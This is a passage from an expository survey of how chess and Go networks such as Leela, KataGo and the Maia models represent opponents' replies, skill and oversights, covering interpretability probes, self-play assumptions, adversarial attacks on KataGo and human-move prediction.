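Probes on a random network did noticeably better for the 1st and 2nd moves than for later ones, so part of the reply can be read from the board with little help from training. Cruz also found the opponent's 4th move harder to read than the player's 5th, even though the 4th comes sooner, and suggests that the network represents the opponent's moves less directly or with more uncertainty. A simpler possible explanation is that the puzzles guarantee the player only one winning move at each turn, while the filter required a predictable reply only at the 2nd move.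 By the 4th move, a losing defender may have several equally bad options, and no probe could reliably guess which one the puzzle lists.

### Threats, guards and caution

The network may also represent replies as facts about what the opponent's pieces attack and defend. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) reported an early hint of this in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*. They trained a network of Leela's type and found one attention head that always attends to the opponent's queen and another that attends about equally to all the opponent's pieces. They think the second head may only be counting material.

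Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network in much more depth. They trained substitutes for its components that break each layer's computation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any one square. Such features are easier to interpret than raw activations. For each of a selection of features, the team wrote a proposed meaning as a rule about the board and checked it against the feature's activations. In the table, precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule on which the feature is active.

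| What the feature appears to mark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Squares where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Squares where an enemy rook or queen could soon give check | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| Squares that an enemy rook defends along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Squares where the player's own queen or rook could give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |

A third of the activations do not fit the label for mating threats. The rook label is very accurate but covers only a quarter of the squares it should. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall partly to the network splitting one human concept across several features.

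They also, in effect, ran the second of the two fairer experiments. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, and the network gives this move a probability of 28.75%. Black has a rook on f7, but a black knight on g7 stands between it and the pawn, so the feature for rook defense is active on g7 and inactive on h7. The team copied the activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook guarded the pawn and could capture the queen. The probability of the queen move dropped to 9.32%, and the activations of several later features for queen attacks on h7 also dropped. In this one position, at least, the network's choice clearly depends on what the opponent could do in reply.

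The team then traced the knight puzzle from Jenner and colleagues. Among the features behind the knight move, they found some for the black pawn's defense of g6 and others for the rook's later attack from h4. The network thus represents the reply as "this pawn guards this square" and stores it on the square where the knight lands. In a harder position, the network gives its highest probability, 42.7%, to a knight sacrifice on e5, and the features behind that move include a plausible reply by the black queen. These readings rest on human interpretation of single cases, so they are weaker evidence than the intervention.

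Representing a guard provides less information than forecasting a reply, because it indicates that the pawn can take the knight but not whether it will. In most positions, though, a good map of threats and guards would be nearly as useful as a forecast, much as registering an object's location can serve most of the functions of a belief about it.

Such a map can also lead the network to choose a worse move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek fed the activations after each layer into the network's output stage to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", 87.3% of which involve a sacrifice. In 68.3%, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move.

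Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Repeating the tests from 2024 showed that the 3rd move's square still mattered, that attention head L12H12 still carried information back from it, and that a probe could still read the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% in solved puzzles. Leela's training search gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits on the forgotten puzzles, so the problem is in the network, not its training target.

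To find out what was overriding the solution, they measured how much each layer favors moves that change some feature of the position. For every legal move m, they took the change Δc(m) in one of the handwritten scores of an old version of Stockfish, such as its score for the opponent's threats, and weighted it by the probability π(m) that the layer gives the move:

preference = sum over m of π(m) Δc(m)

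Early and middle layers favored attacking moves, and late layers shifted toward moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. The team then steered the network by adding a vector to its layer 13 activations to make it give less weight to opponent threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the best setting, the network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before.

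The caution that steering removed is a response to threats on the board in general. It determines the move even in puzzles where the network has computed a line that leaves the opponent no good reply, which would be odd if the network chose its move by predicting that reply. The forgotten puzzles also show that the move a network plays may not reveal what it has computed.

### Go networks

Researchers studying the internals of AlphaZero-type networks began by looking for human concepts. According to Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), a team from DeepMind and Google Brain used linear probes in 2022 to show that AlphaZero represents many human chess concepts, and to trace where in the network and when in training they appear. The team was not looking for predictions of the opponent's replies.

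*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) trained linear probes to predict, from a Go network's activations on a position, which Go terms appeared in people's comments on that position. The probes worked on both an imitation-learning network and a reinforcement-learning network, and they worked best on later layers. One of the terms was *atari*, which means that a group of stones is one move from capture. However, a network can represent that a group is in atari without representing whether the opponent will capture it. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) broke down the value estimates of KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, into the effects of combinations of stones. Most of the combinations it extracted involved many stones.

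Du's own experiments used Leela Zero, a Go program that copies the design of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Du studied how it evaluates a ladder, a long series of forced replies. The attacker repeatedly threatens to capture a chain of stones, and the defender extends the chain to escape each time, so the pattern runs diagonally across the board until the chain reaches the edge and is captured. If the defender already has a stone on that path, the chain usually escapes. Over 50 pairs of boards, Leela Zero's policy network typically gave the ladder move a probability of 39.7% when the path was clear and 3.4% when a stone was in the way.

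The network therefore evaluates a sequence of replies correctly without any search, but patching suggests that it doesn't go through them one at a time. Each layer has 256 channels, each with one activation per board point. Patching just one of these channels in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the difference between the two kinds of board. Information in this network can travel at most two points per layer in each direction, and the network's evaluation of the ladder formed almost as soon as information about the blocking stone could arrive. That fits a check for stones along the diagonal better than a calculation of each reply in turn. If so, the network has learned where ladders lead and need not represent the defender who makes the forced moves.

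The most explicit forecast of replies in a Go network is one that its designer put there. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gave KataGo an extra output that predicts the opponent's next move, an idea he took from Facebook's earlier Go program Darkforest. Training adds a penalty for poor predictions:

−0.15 × sum over m of π_opp(m) log π̂_opp(m)

Here π̂_opp is the network's forecast, and π_opp is the move probabilities that KataGo's search produces one turn later, when it plays the other side. Adding the forecast modestly but clearly improved learning, although KataGo never uses it to choose a move. Wu recommends the same method for one-player tasks, where a network could predict its own future actions or treat the environment as the other agent. He values it as a source of extra training data and does not claim that it helps the network understand opponents.

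KataGo also makes this forecast before it has chosen its own move. The forecast that minimises the penalty is an average over the moves KataGo might play, each weighted by how often it plays it:

π̂_opp(r) = sum over m of P(m) × π(r after m)

Both players in training are KataGo, so to predict the reply well, the network must predict its own choice of moves. The output does model the opponent, but it would fail the own-plan test, because training never required the opponent's way of choosing moves to differ from the network's own.

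### The best reply or this opponent's reply?

The chess experiments have the same problem in a less obvious form. When a probe reads the second move from Leela's activations, it could be detecting the best reply in the position, the reply Leela would choose if it were playing the other side, or the reply this opponent will make. In the filtered puzzles, all three are nearly always the same. In the knight puzzle, Black has only one response, so a beginner, a grandmaster and a player who wanted to lose would all take the knight. The network could simply be representing a fact about chess there, like the fact that a bishop stays on squares of one color.

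Leela trained only against strong copies of itself, so its training did not distinguish the best reply from the opponent's reply. There may therefore be no fact about which of the two the network represents. This is a reason to doubt that it models opponents, because a forecast of a particular opponent's reply must be able to change when the opponent does. The version that Jenner and colleagues and Cruz studied takes in only the current position, so its forecast for a given position is the same for every opponent.

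Researchers could separate two of the three candidates with existing networks. They would need positions where Leela's policy network, given the opponent's side, picks the wrong reply but a deep search finds the right one. A probe trained on ordinary puzzles could then show whether the activations for the original position match the network's wrong reply or the correct one. Such cases are rare in the data used so far because the filters keep only positions where even a weak network finds the reply.

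Testing whether a network forecasts a particular opponent's replies would require varying the opponent. For example, researchers could train a network against a greedy player that takes every piece offered to it and a timid one that never does, and tell the network which of them it faces. They would then test it in new positions where the opponent loses by taking an offered knight but keeps the game even by declining it. A network that represents only best replies would represent declining for both opponents, while one that forecasts its particular opponent's reply would represent a capture when facing the greedy player, and offer the knight. In such a network, patching the representation of the reply from a game against the greedy player into a game against the timid one should make the network offer the knight there too.

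Jenner, Cruz, Sandmann, Lin and their colleagues do not report an experiment of this kind. Networks trained against human-like opponents would be more promising subjects than Leela because their opponents differ from one another. The Maia models would be too, because they predict the moves of human players of a given strength, and those players also differ.

Even a clear success would show only that the network predicts behavior, since "takes whatever is offered" describes a habit rather than a goal. Testing for goal attribution would require opponents with different goals, such as one playing to win and another content with a draw, and positions where those goals call for different replies. In Leela's self-play games, both sides always play for the best result they can get. Because that goal never varies, the network doesn't need to keep track of it, and can build it into every evaluation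 without representing it anywhere as the opponent's goal.

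## Do self-play engines assume that opponents play as they do?

When engines such as Leela and KataGo search during a match, they have to choose moves for the opponent too. They have no separate model of the opponent, so they use the network that picks their own moves.

### From minimax to self-play

The oldest rule for choosing the opponent's moves is minimax. It gives each position s a value V(s) for the engine. If the game is over, V(s) is the result. Otherwise, it depends on the positions s′ that are one move away:

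- On the engine's turn, V(s) = maximum over s′ of V(s′)
- On the opponent's turn, V(s) = minimum over s′ of V(s′)

Carmel and Markovitch (1994), in *The M\* Algorithm*, interpret minimax as assuming that the opponent uses the same strategy as the player, and point out that minimax programs therefore play a novice exactly as they play an expert. In a later paper, *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (1996), they describe minimax as a rule for a player that knows nothing about how its opponent decides. The formula fits both readings, because taking the minimum can be a forecast that the opponent will find the most damaging reply or a precaution in case it does. Sturtevant and Bowling (2006), in *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents*, note that with a perfect evaluation of positions, minimax guarantees a minimum score against any opponent.

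AlphaZero uses a different method, Monte Carlo tree search, which adds positions to a tree one at a time. Each walk down the tree starts at the current position and picks moves for both sides until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give the rule for picking each move m:

- On the engine's turn, take the highest Q(m) + α p(m) √(N − 1) / (1 + n(m))
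- On the opponent's turn, take the lowest Q(m) − α p(m) √(N − 1) / (1 + n(m))

Q(m) is the average value to the engine of the positions searched after m, and p(m) is the probability that the network gives m. N is the number of positions in the tree from this point on, n(m) is the number that follow m, and α is a constant. The second term steers the search toward moves that the network favors but the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turn only the signs change, and p(m) still comes from the engine's own network.

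AlphaZero can use one network for both sides because the network receives the board from the viewpoint of the player to move (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). A win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A position worth 0.6 to White is therefore worth −0.6 to Black, so the search flips the sign of the value at each turn.

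The same assumption enters a second time in training. The search picks the moves for both players in each self-play game, and the network then learns from the result z by reducing this loss:

(z − v)² − sum over m of π(m) log p(m) + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value estimate v, the second trains p to match the search's move probabilities π, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small. The estimate that minimises the first term is the average result of the training games that pass through s:

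v(s) ≈ E[z | s, both sides play π]

Silver and colleagues write v as E[z | s], which doesn't specify the players, but v is the expected result of a game between two copies of the engine. It is weaker than a minimax value, which accounts for every legal reply and not just those a copy of the engine tends to make. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes self-play as modelling the opponent with the agent's own policy, with the roles reversed, and warns that an agent trained against its current version can overfit.

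### A draw or a trap

Suppose an engine has two moves. Move A leads to a certain draw. Move B loses to one reply that is hard to find, and wins after any other. The human opponent finds that reply 30% of the time. With a win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, the moves have these values:

| | Against a copy of the engine | Against this human |
|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Move B | 0 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |

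A copy of the engine would find the reply, so the engine plays A and gives up an average of 0.2 points. B is the better choice against anyone who finds the reply less than half the time. In a tree search, B's value would not be exactly 0. If 95 of 100 walks through B followed the right reply, Q(B) would be 0.05. A longer search brings it closer to 0, so searching more makes the engine less likely to set the trap. (Some chess engines have a "contempt" setting that makes them avoid draws against weaker players.)

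Sturtevant and Bowling describe a real case involving the checkers program Chinook. Chinook had proved that a line was a draw, but human observers wrongly thought it was winning for the program. When Chinook made a move that led to an obvious draw, the observers took this for a bug. The program had no way to choose the move most likely to provoke a mistake from among theoretically drawn moves.

The assumption can also make an engine overvalue a move. If its network misses the hard reply, the engine will value B at close to 1 and play it, even against an opponent who knows the reply.

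### When the assumption is safe

In a two-player zero-sum game, an engine that has reached an equilibrium loses nothing by being wrong about its opponent. Let u(σ, τ) be the engine's average score when it plays strategy σ and the opponent plays τ, and let τ* be the opponent's equilibrium strategy. The opponent can't gain by switching away from τ*, and in a zero-sum game the engine loses only what the opponent gains, so

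u(σ, τ) ≥ u(σ, τ*) for every τ

If an engine plays a minimax equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who departs from the engine's forecast can only leave the engine's expected score unchanged or improve it. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that sound self-play methods converge to such an equilibrium in these games, but that self-play alone doesn't guarantee good results with humans in games involving cooperation, even with infinite computing power.

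Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate the difference between competitive and cooperative play with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the AI picks a branch where it expects 3 points, but the human errs and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, where both players receive the same score, the AI picks a branch expecting the human to choose the option worth 8, but the human errs and both get 1.

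With three or more players, the gain from one opponent's mistake can go to another opponent. There may also be several equilibria with different values, and a player following one of them isn't guaranteed its value if the others follow another. Sturtevant and Bowling measured the effect of wrongly assuming that opponents play the same way in three-player Spades, a card game in which players bid on how many tricks they will take, with all cards visible. One type of program tried to avoid taking more tricks than it had bid, which is usually the better strategy, and the other tried to take as many as possible. When each type assumed that everybody played as it did, the first type won only 44.0% of games, where 50% would be even. Giving only the first type a correct model of the other raised its share to 59.0%, and giving both types correct models raised it to 74.7%.

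*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found a similar contrast with DORA, an agent trained purely by self-play on a version of Diplomacy without messages. In a two-player variant, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, a single DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, where an equally strong player would score 14.3%. A single SearchBot did even worse against six DORAs, scoring only 1.1%.

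Two separate training runs of DORA were also poor partners. One copy from either run scored only 3% to 8% among six from the other. Players in Diplomacy have to support one another's moves, and a supporting order works only if it matches the move exactly. Each run can settle on its own choice of who attacks and who supports, so the assumption "others play as I do" can fail even for an agent trained by the same program. (Hanabi partners have the same trouble.)

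### The attacks on KataGo

In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, an engine's assumption that its opponent plays as it does is guaranteed to be safe only if the engine plays an equilibrium strategy, and engines only approximate one. Wang and colleagues exploited this by training an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. They changed the adversary's tree search so that on KataGo's turns it sampled moves from KataGo's network instead of its own. KataGo's search still modeled its opponent as another copy of KataGo.

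The adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. The adversary otherwise plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and used it unaided to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

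The benefit of modeling KataGo accurately depended on the attack. An earlier adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon. Against a KataGo that searched 8 positions per move, it won 88% of games when it predicted KataGo's moves by running KataGo's full search, but 15% when it used only KataGo's network. For the ring attack, the more accurate prediction made no difference when KataGo searched up to 128 positions per move.

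KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The immediate fault was that KataGo failed to recognise that the ring was in danger. Self-play may explain why training did not correct this. A copy with the same fault rarely attacks the ring, so KataGo's estimates could be fairly accurate for games against itself and still be badly wrong against an opponent who knows to attack the ring.

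KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against an updated KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then attacked a later KataGo that had received more of this training, and two defended systems of their own. In the table, each defender searches 65,536 positions per move.

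| Defense | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Self-play from positions with rings, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 42% |
| A transformer instead of KataGo's type of network | 78% |

All three adversaries used variants of the ring attack. The transformer's defeat suggests that KataGo's network design did not cause the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. They suggest that playing only an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. The defenses did increase the compute needed for attacks. After the nine rounds, another new adversary won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The defenders learned to handle particular attacks but still could not detect that an opponent was unlike themselves. Tseng and colleagues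 mention a defender that keeps learning during play as one possible remedy.

Similar weaknesses appear in other games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that people could fairly consistently beat agents trained for a two-player fighting game by holding a defensive posture and timing low kicks. Training against a varied set of opponents made the agents harder to exploit. *GARIP* (2026) measured how often a newly trained opponent beat self-play agents in four board games. Keeping an agent close to a running average of its own policy helped in Connect Four and Othello, where plain self-play cycles as it did in the cup game. In a small game without such cycles, it only made the agent weaker.

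### Human partners in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested the cooperative case in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn shared points for each onion soup they deliver. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but far worse with a network trained to imitate human players. An agent trained with that network as its partner scored much higher, so the partner's clumsiness explained only part of the drop. The pattern was the same but weaker with real people.

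Carroll and colleagues give an example of how the assumption causes trouble. One pot holds a finished soup and another still needs an onion. The best plan is for the human to add the onion while the agent serves the soup, but the human is already going for a plate. An agent that expects the human to follow this plan also goes for a plate, and nobody adds the onion. They also tried a planner that worked out the best joint plan, took one step and planned again after seeing what its partner did. It also did poorly, because each new plan assumed an ideal partner.

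Later researchers trained agents with a wider range of partners, but this helps only if the partners differ in relevant ways, such as in their goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had trained with a pool of self-play partners and still spoiled a human's attempt to cook tomato soup. All its training partners had learned from the game's reward, which favored onion soup, so it had never trained with one that tried to make tomato soup.

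*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with partners chosen to have different habits of working together. In one kitchen, people scored slightly but significantly higher with this agent than with an expert human. Habits from ordinary self-play were a good match in only half of the situations where the habits called for different actions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners and improved on earlier methods, including in a study with 73 people.

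### An opponent model, or a model of itself used twice?

In the broad sense, these engines have an opponent model, because p(m) on the opponent's turn is a forecast. But AlphaZero's forecast contains nothing specific to the opponent. It would fail the own-plan test, because an engine playing the other side of the same position uses the same p(m) to plan its own move. The network's input includes the last eight positions, but in training these always came from its own games, so training did not reward it for telling opponents apart.

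An agent that predicts others with its own policy can still adjust for their goals. Raileanu and colleagues built an agent that did this by running its policy with different goals. AlphaZero has no input for an opponent's goal or skill, so it can't adjust for either.

Carmel and Markovitch define a player as a strategy paired with an opponent model, which is itself a player. By this definition, AlphaZero is a player whose opponent model is AlphaZero. The search could use a different opponent model, as Carmel and Markovitch's own algorithm does. They found that a correct model improved play and an inaccurate one could harm it. Sturtevant and Bowling add that in two-player games, the benefit of such models has not outweighed the loss of search depth from using them.

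The value estimate v has no such place. It is a single number that already averages over how a copy of the engine would play the rest of the game, so nobody can replace the copy with a human. Even if the engine's search used a perfect forecast of this human's next reply, it would still evaluate the position after that reply as if a copy of the engine took over from the human. Wang and colleagues' adversary avoided this problem because its value estimates, like its forecasts, came from games against KataGo.

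## What do models trained on human games learn about the players?

Leela and KataGo use their own policies to predict every opponent's moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) instead trained an AlphaZero-style network, Maia, to predict the next move a person made in a recorded game, whether or not the move was good. Maia has nine versions, each for players near a different rating from 1100 to 1900.

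For each recorded move m, training penalises Maia by −log p(m), where p(m) is the probability it gave that move. The average penalty is lowest when Maia's probabilities match how often players at that rating choose each move. In the earlier example of a trap, human opponents find the one good reply 30% of the time. A self-play engine learns to give that reply a probability close to 1, while a Maia trained on such players should give it 0.3. Because human-like networks can estimate how often people make such mistakes, designers also use them to train engines that beat people. Maia plays without search. Tree search makes AlphaZero much stronger, but it tended to worsen predictions of human moves.

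### From Maia to Maia-3

Researchers usually score these models by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played. The nine Maia models learned separately, so their predictions could be inconsistent from one skill level to the next. One model might predict that players avoid a mistake, while the model for slightly better players predicts that they make it.

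*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the original Maia models with one network that takes both players' ratings as input. The network learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each of 11 rating ranges, and the two players' vectors adjust which features of the board its attention picks out. The opponent's rating is included because people may play more cautiously against someone stronger and more aggressively against someone weaker. Games between unequal players are rare, so the team made them more frequent in training. In 27% of sampled positions, Maia-2's probability for the correct move rose steadily with the rating, compared with 1% for the original Maias.

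Maia-3, from Monroe and colleagues, uses the network design that made Leela stronger. The table gives each model's accuracy on the same 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games.

| Model | What it receives about the players' skill | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | The mover's approximate rating, through the choice of version | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | The rating ranges of both players | 52.0% |
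| Maia-3 (2026) | The ratings of both players | 57.1% |

Maia-2's lead was larger in its own paper's test on slower games, where it matched 53.3% of human moves and the best single Maia matched 51.4%. The best Leela version in that test matched 44.5% without training on any human moves. Much of a model's accuracy therefore comes from skill at chess, and only the remainder from learning how people play. Accuracy also cannot approach 100%, because people with the same rating choose different moves in the same position. Monroe and colleagues suspect a ceiling of around 50% for weak and intermediate players.

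Some of Maia-3's improvement comes from also receiving the previous seven positions. In a small version of the network, they raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, and using 31 previous positions did not raise it further. The current position contains almost everything needed to find the best move in chess, so the earlier ones probably help because they contain information about the player. Monroe and colleagues suggest this could include plans and weaknesses but did not test which the network detects. The previous best model, Allie, from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), reads the whole game so far and reached 55.7%, or 55.9% with search.

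The clock also provides information about the player. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), a network given the clock as input predicted moves more accurately than one without it, by 0.73 percentage points overall and by 2.45 points when the player was almost out of time.

### Models of one person

Many players share the same rating. To model individuals, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, further trained a separate copy of the Maia model for 1900-rated players on each of 400 players' games. The copies were on average 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the Maia model closest to the player's rating, but they needed a lot of data.

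| Games by the player | Nearest Maia | Individual model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Memorised openings don't explain the gain. By the 30th move, only 0.02% of positions had occurred in the player's training games, and the individual models were still clearly more accurate. Both kinds of model predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones, but the individual models were more accurate at every level of move quality, including blunders (moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points). Early attempts with grandmasters did not bring the same gains.

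The team could also use the models to identify who had played a set of games. They ran all 400 models on the games and picked the one with the most correct predictions. With 100 games, this was right 98.3% of the time, compared with 0.25% for random guessing and 1.4% for a simple classifier that used only the size of each player's errors. When the team used only blunders, accuracy rose slightly to 98.9%, so people differ in which mistakes they make as well as in how many. Openings make the task much easier, and accuracy fell to 55% when the team removed the first 30 moves of each game.

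Identification this good doesn't require a detailed portrait of each player, because a small advantage adds up over many moves. Suppose that each wrong model predicts a move correctly with probability p, which is at least 0.5, and the right model with probability p(1 + ε). If the moves are independent, the right model among n will come out ahead with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of moves m satisfies

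m > (24/ε²) × (ln n + ln(1/δ))

For 400 players, accuracies of 50% and 55% (so ε = 0.1) and a 90% chance of success, the formula gives about 19,900 moves. This is a conservative bound, and in practice 100 games, or roughly 4,000 of the player's moves, were more than enough.

Few people have played 5,000 games online. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the requirement to about 20 with a model called Maia4All. They started from Maia-2 and worked in two steps:

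1. They replaced the vectors for rating ranges with one vector per person for a set of frequent players at every level, called prototypes, and trained the whole network on their games.
2. For a new player, a second network finds the most similar prototypes. A weighted average of their vectors becomes the new player's starting vector, and further training on the player's own games adjusts only that vector.

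With 20 games, Maia4All reached 53.2% accuracy, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2. The matching network could also identify a player among 1,100 candidates from 20 games with 89% accuracy, though the candidates were prototypes whose other games it had trained on. The plotted vectors of new players lay roughly along a line from weak to strong, with some scatter that the team attributes to style. Each vector works in positions the player has never reached, so Maia4All passes the transfer test for new situations.

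### Does matching moves mean matching style?

In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) doubt that move-matching accuracy measures style. They gave Maia-2 a vector for each of 16 chess champions, which raised its average accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%. Adding a short tree search cut accuracy to 26.3%.

They then compared the model's overall mix of moves with the champion's. They compressed the boards before and after each move into a point on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into a 15-by-15 grid, and measured how differently the model's and the champion's moves were spread across the cells. A score of 0 means the two spreads are identical. The original Maia-2 scored 0.159, adding champion vectors lowered this to 0.141, and adding search as well lowered it to 0.101. Two sets of games by the same champion scored 0.046 on average. By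 this measure, search brought the model closer to the champions, even though it sharply reduced accuracy.

The two measures can disagree because the mix of moves doesn't show which move was played in which position. If a player attacks in half of all positions and defends in the other half, a model that does the reverse in every position has the right mix but never matches a move. Sogliuzzo and colleagues also warn that search and compression may simply have smoothed the distributions. Their result is a good reason not to equate accuracy with style, but the new measure is still unproven.

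### Skill inside the networks

Maia-2 and Maia-3 use player ratings that they receive as input. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) studied a network that had to infer players' skill from the game records. It learned to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million Lichess games, without being given ratings or the rules of chess.

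Karvonen trained a linear probe on the network's activations partway through a game to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights. This result passes the input test, but whose skill the network represents is less clear. Most online games pair players of similar strength, so the probe could succeed by detecting the general level of play, including Black's mistakes.

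Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the network's activations as it played against Stockfish's weakest setting. This raised its win rate slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the difference instead lowered the win rate to 11.9%, though over 98% of the network's moves were still legal. Adding the difference had a larger effect in games that began with 20 random moves, raising the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The probe classified 99.4% of such games as played by weak players. The network had apparently been continuing these games as weak players would, and the intervention partly corrected this.

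In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) later trained copies of Karvonen's network, each on the games of one grandmaster. Because elite players' styles largely overlap, they look for differences in the copies' activations and in the probabilities each copy gives to each player's moves, as well as in which moves each copy matches.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, asked what changes inside Maia-3 when only the rating input changes. The version he studied has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 attention heads each. He removed one head at a time and recorded how much the network's raw score for a particular move changed. He then averaged the layer numbers, giving more weight to layers whose heads had larger effects:

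center of mass = sum of (layer × size of change) / sum of (size of change)

Suppose removing heads in layer 2 changes the score by 3 in total and removing heads in layer 6 changes it by 1. The center is then (2 × 3 + 6 × 1)/4 = 3. If the effect in layer 6 grows to 3, the center moves to 4, even though the effect in layer 2 hasn't changed.

Litman applied this to forks, moves that attack the enemy king and queen at once. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, the center moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It moved deeper at each of the 18 steps in rating, and shuffling the ratings did not produce shifts this large. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times more influential on knight forks.

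A change of preferred move can't explain the shift, because Litman used only positions where the fork was the network's top choice at every rating. Growing confidence can't explain it either, because the centers for blunders also moved 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper even though the blunders became less probable. A measure that removes no heads gave a similar result. At higher ratings, a fork's score took more layers to reach 75% of its final value.

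Litman notes that the shift resembles how human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise, but the network's layers don't correspond to moves of planning. When he compared puzzles with the best alternative moves in the same positions, the extra shift was no larger for checkmates in three than for checkmates in one. The rating input changes which parts of the network determine the move, but that doesn't mean Maia-3 simulates how far a player looks ahead.

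### What a player has overlooked

Chess players can see every piece but still wrongly believe that a rook is safe. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant evidence on whether a network represents such oversights in *Playing Dumb*. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. In these positions, the player's move differs from the best move, which almost never happened in Leela's puzzles.

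The team trained probes for 172 facts about the board, such as whether the opponent attacks a piece more times than its owner defends it. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and changing the rating input barely affected their accuracy. Maia-2's activations therefore still contain information about a threat when the model predicts a move that ignores it.

The team then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, training a separate copy for each of 71 facts. For ratings below 1200, the network then chose the best move in 82.8% of positions, up from 14.4%. The share was still 80.0% when the new layer had trained only on activations from the highest rating. In another experiment, strengthening features associated with the relevant fact raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

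This resembles the false-belief story in one respect. The guard knows that the gold has moved but still predicts that the runner will go left. Similarly, Maia-2 represents a threat in its activations but still predicts a move that ignores it. However, the probes are stable partly because Maia-2 processes the board before the rating has any influence, so a low rating can do little to erase the representation of a threat.

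A rule about behavior would produce the same forecasts. Maia-2 may have learned that threats have less influence on the moves of low-rated players, which doesn't require it to represent what any player has noticed. It receives only the current position and the ratings, so it can't track what an individual has noticed. If 60% of players at some level miss a threat, its best forecast is a mixture of the moves they play and the moves the other 40% play.

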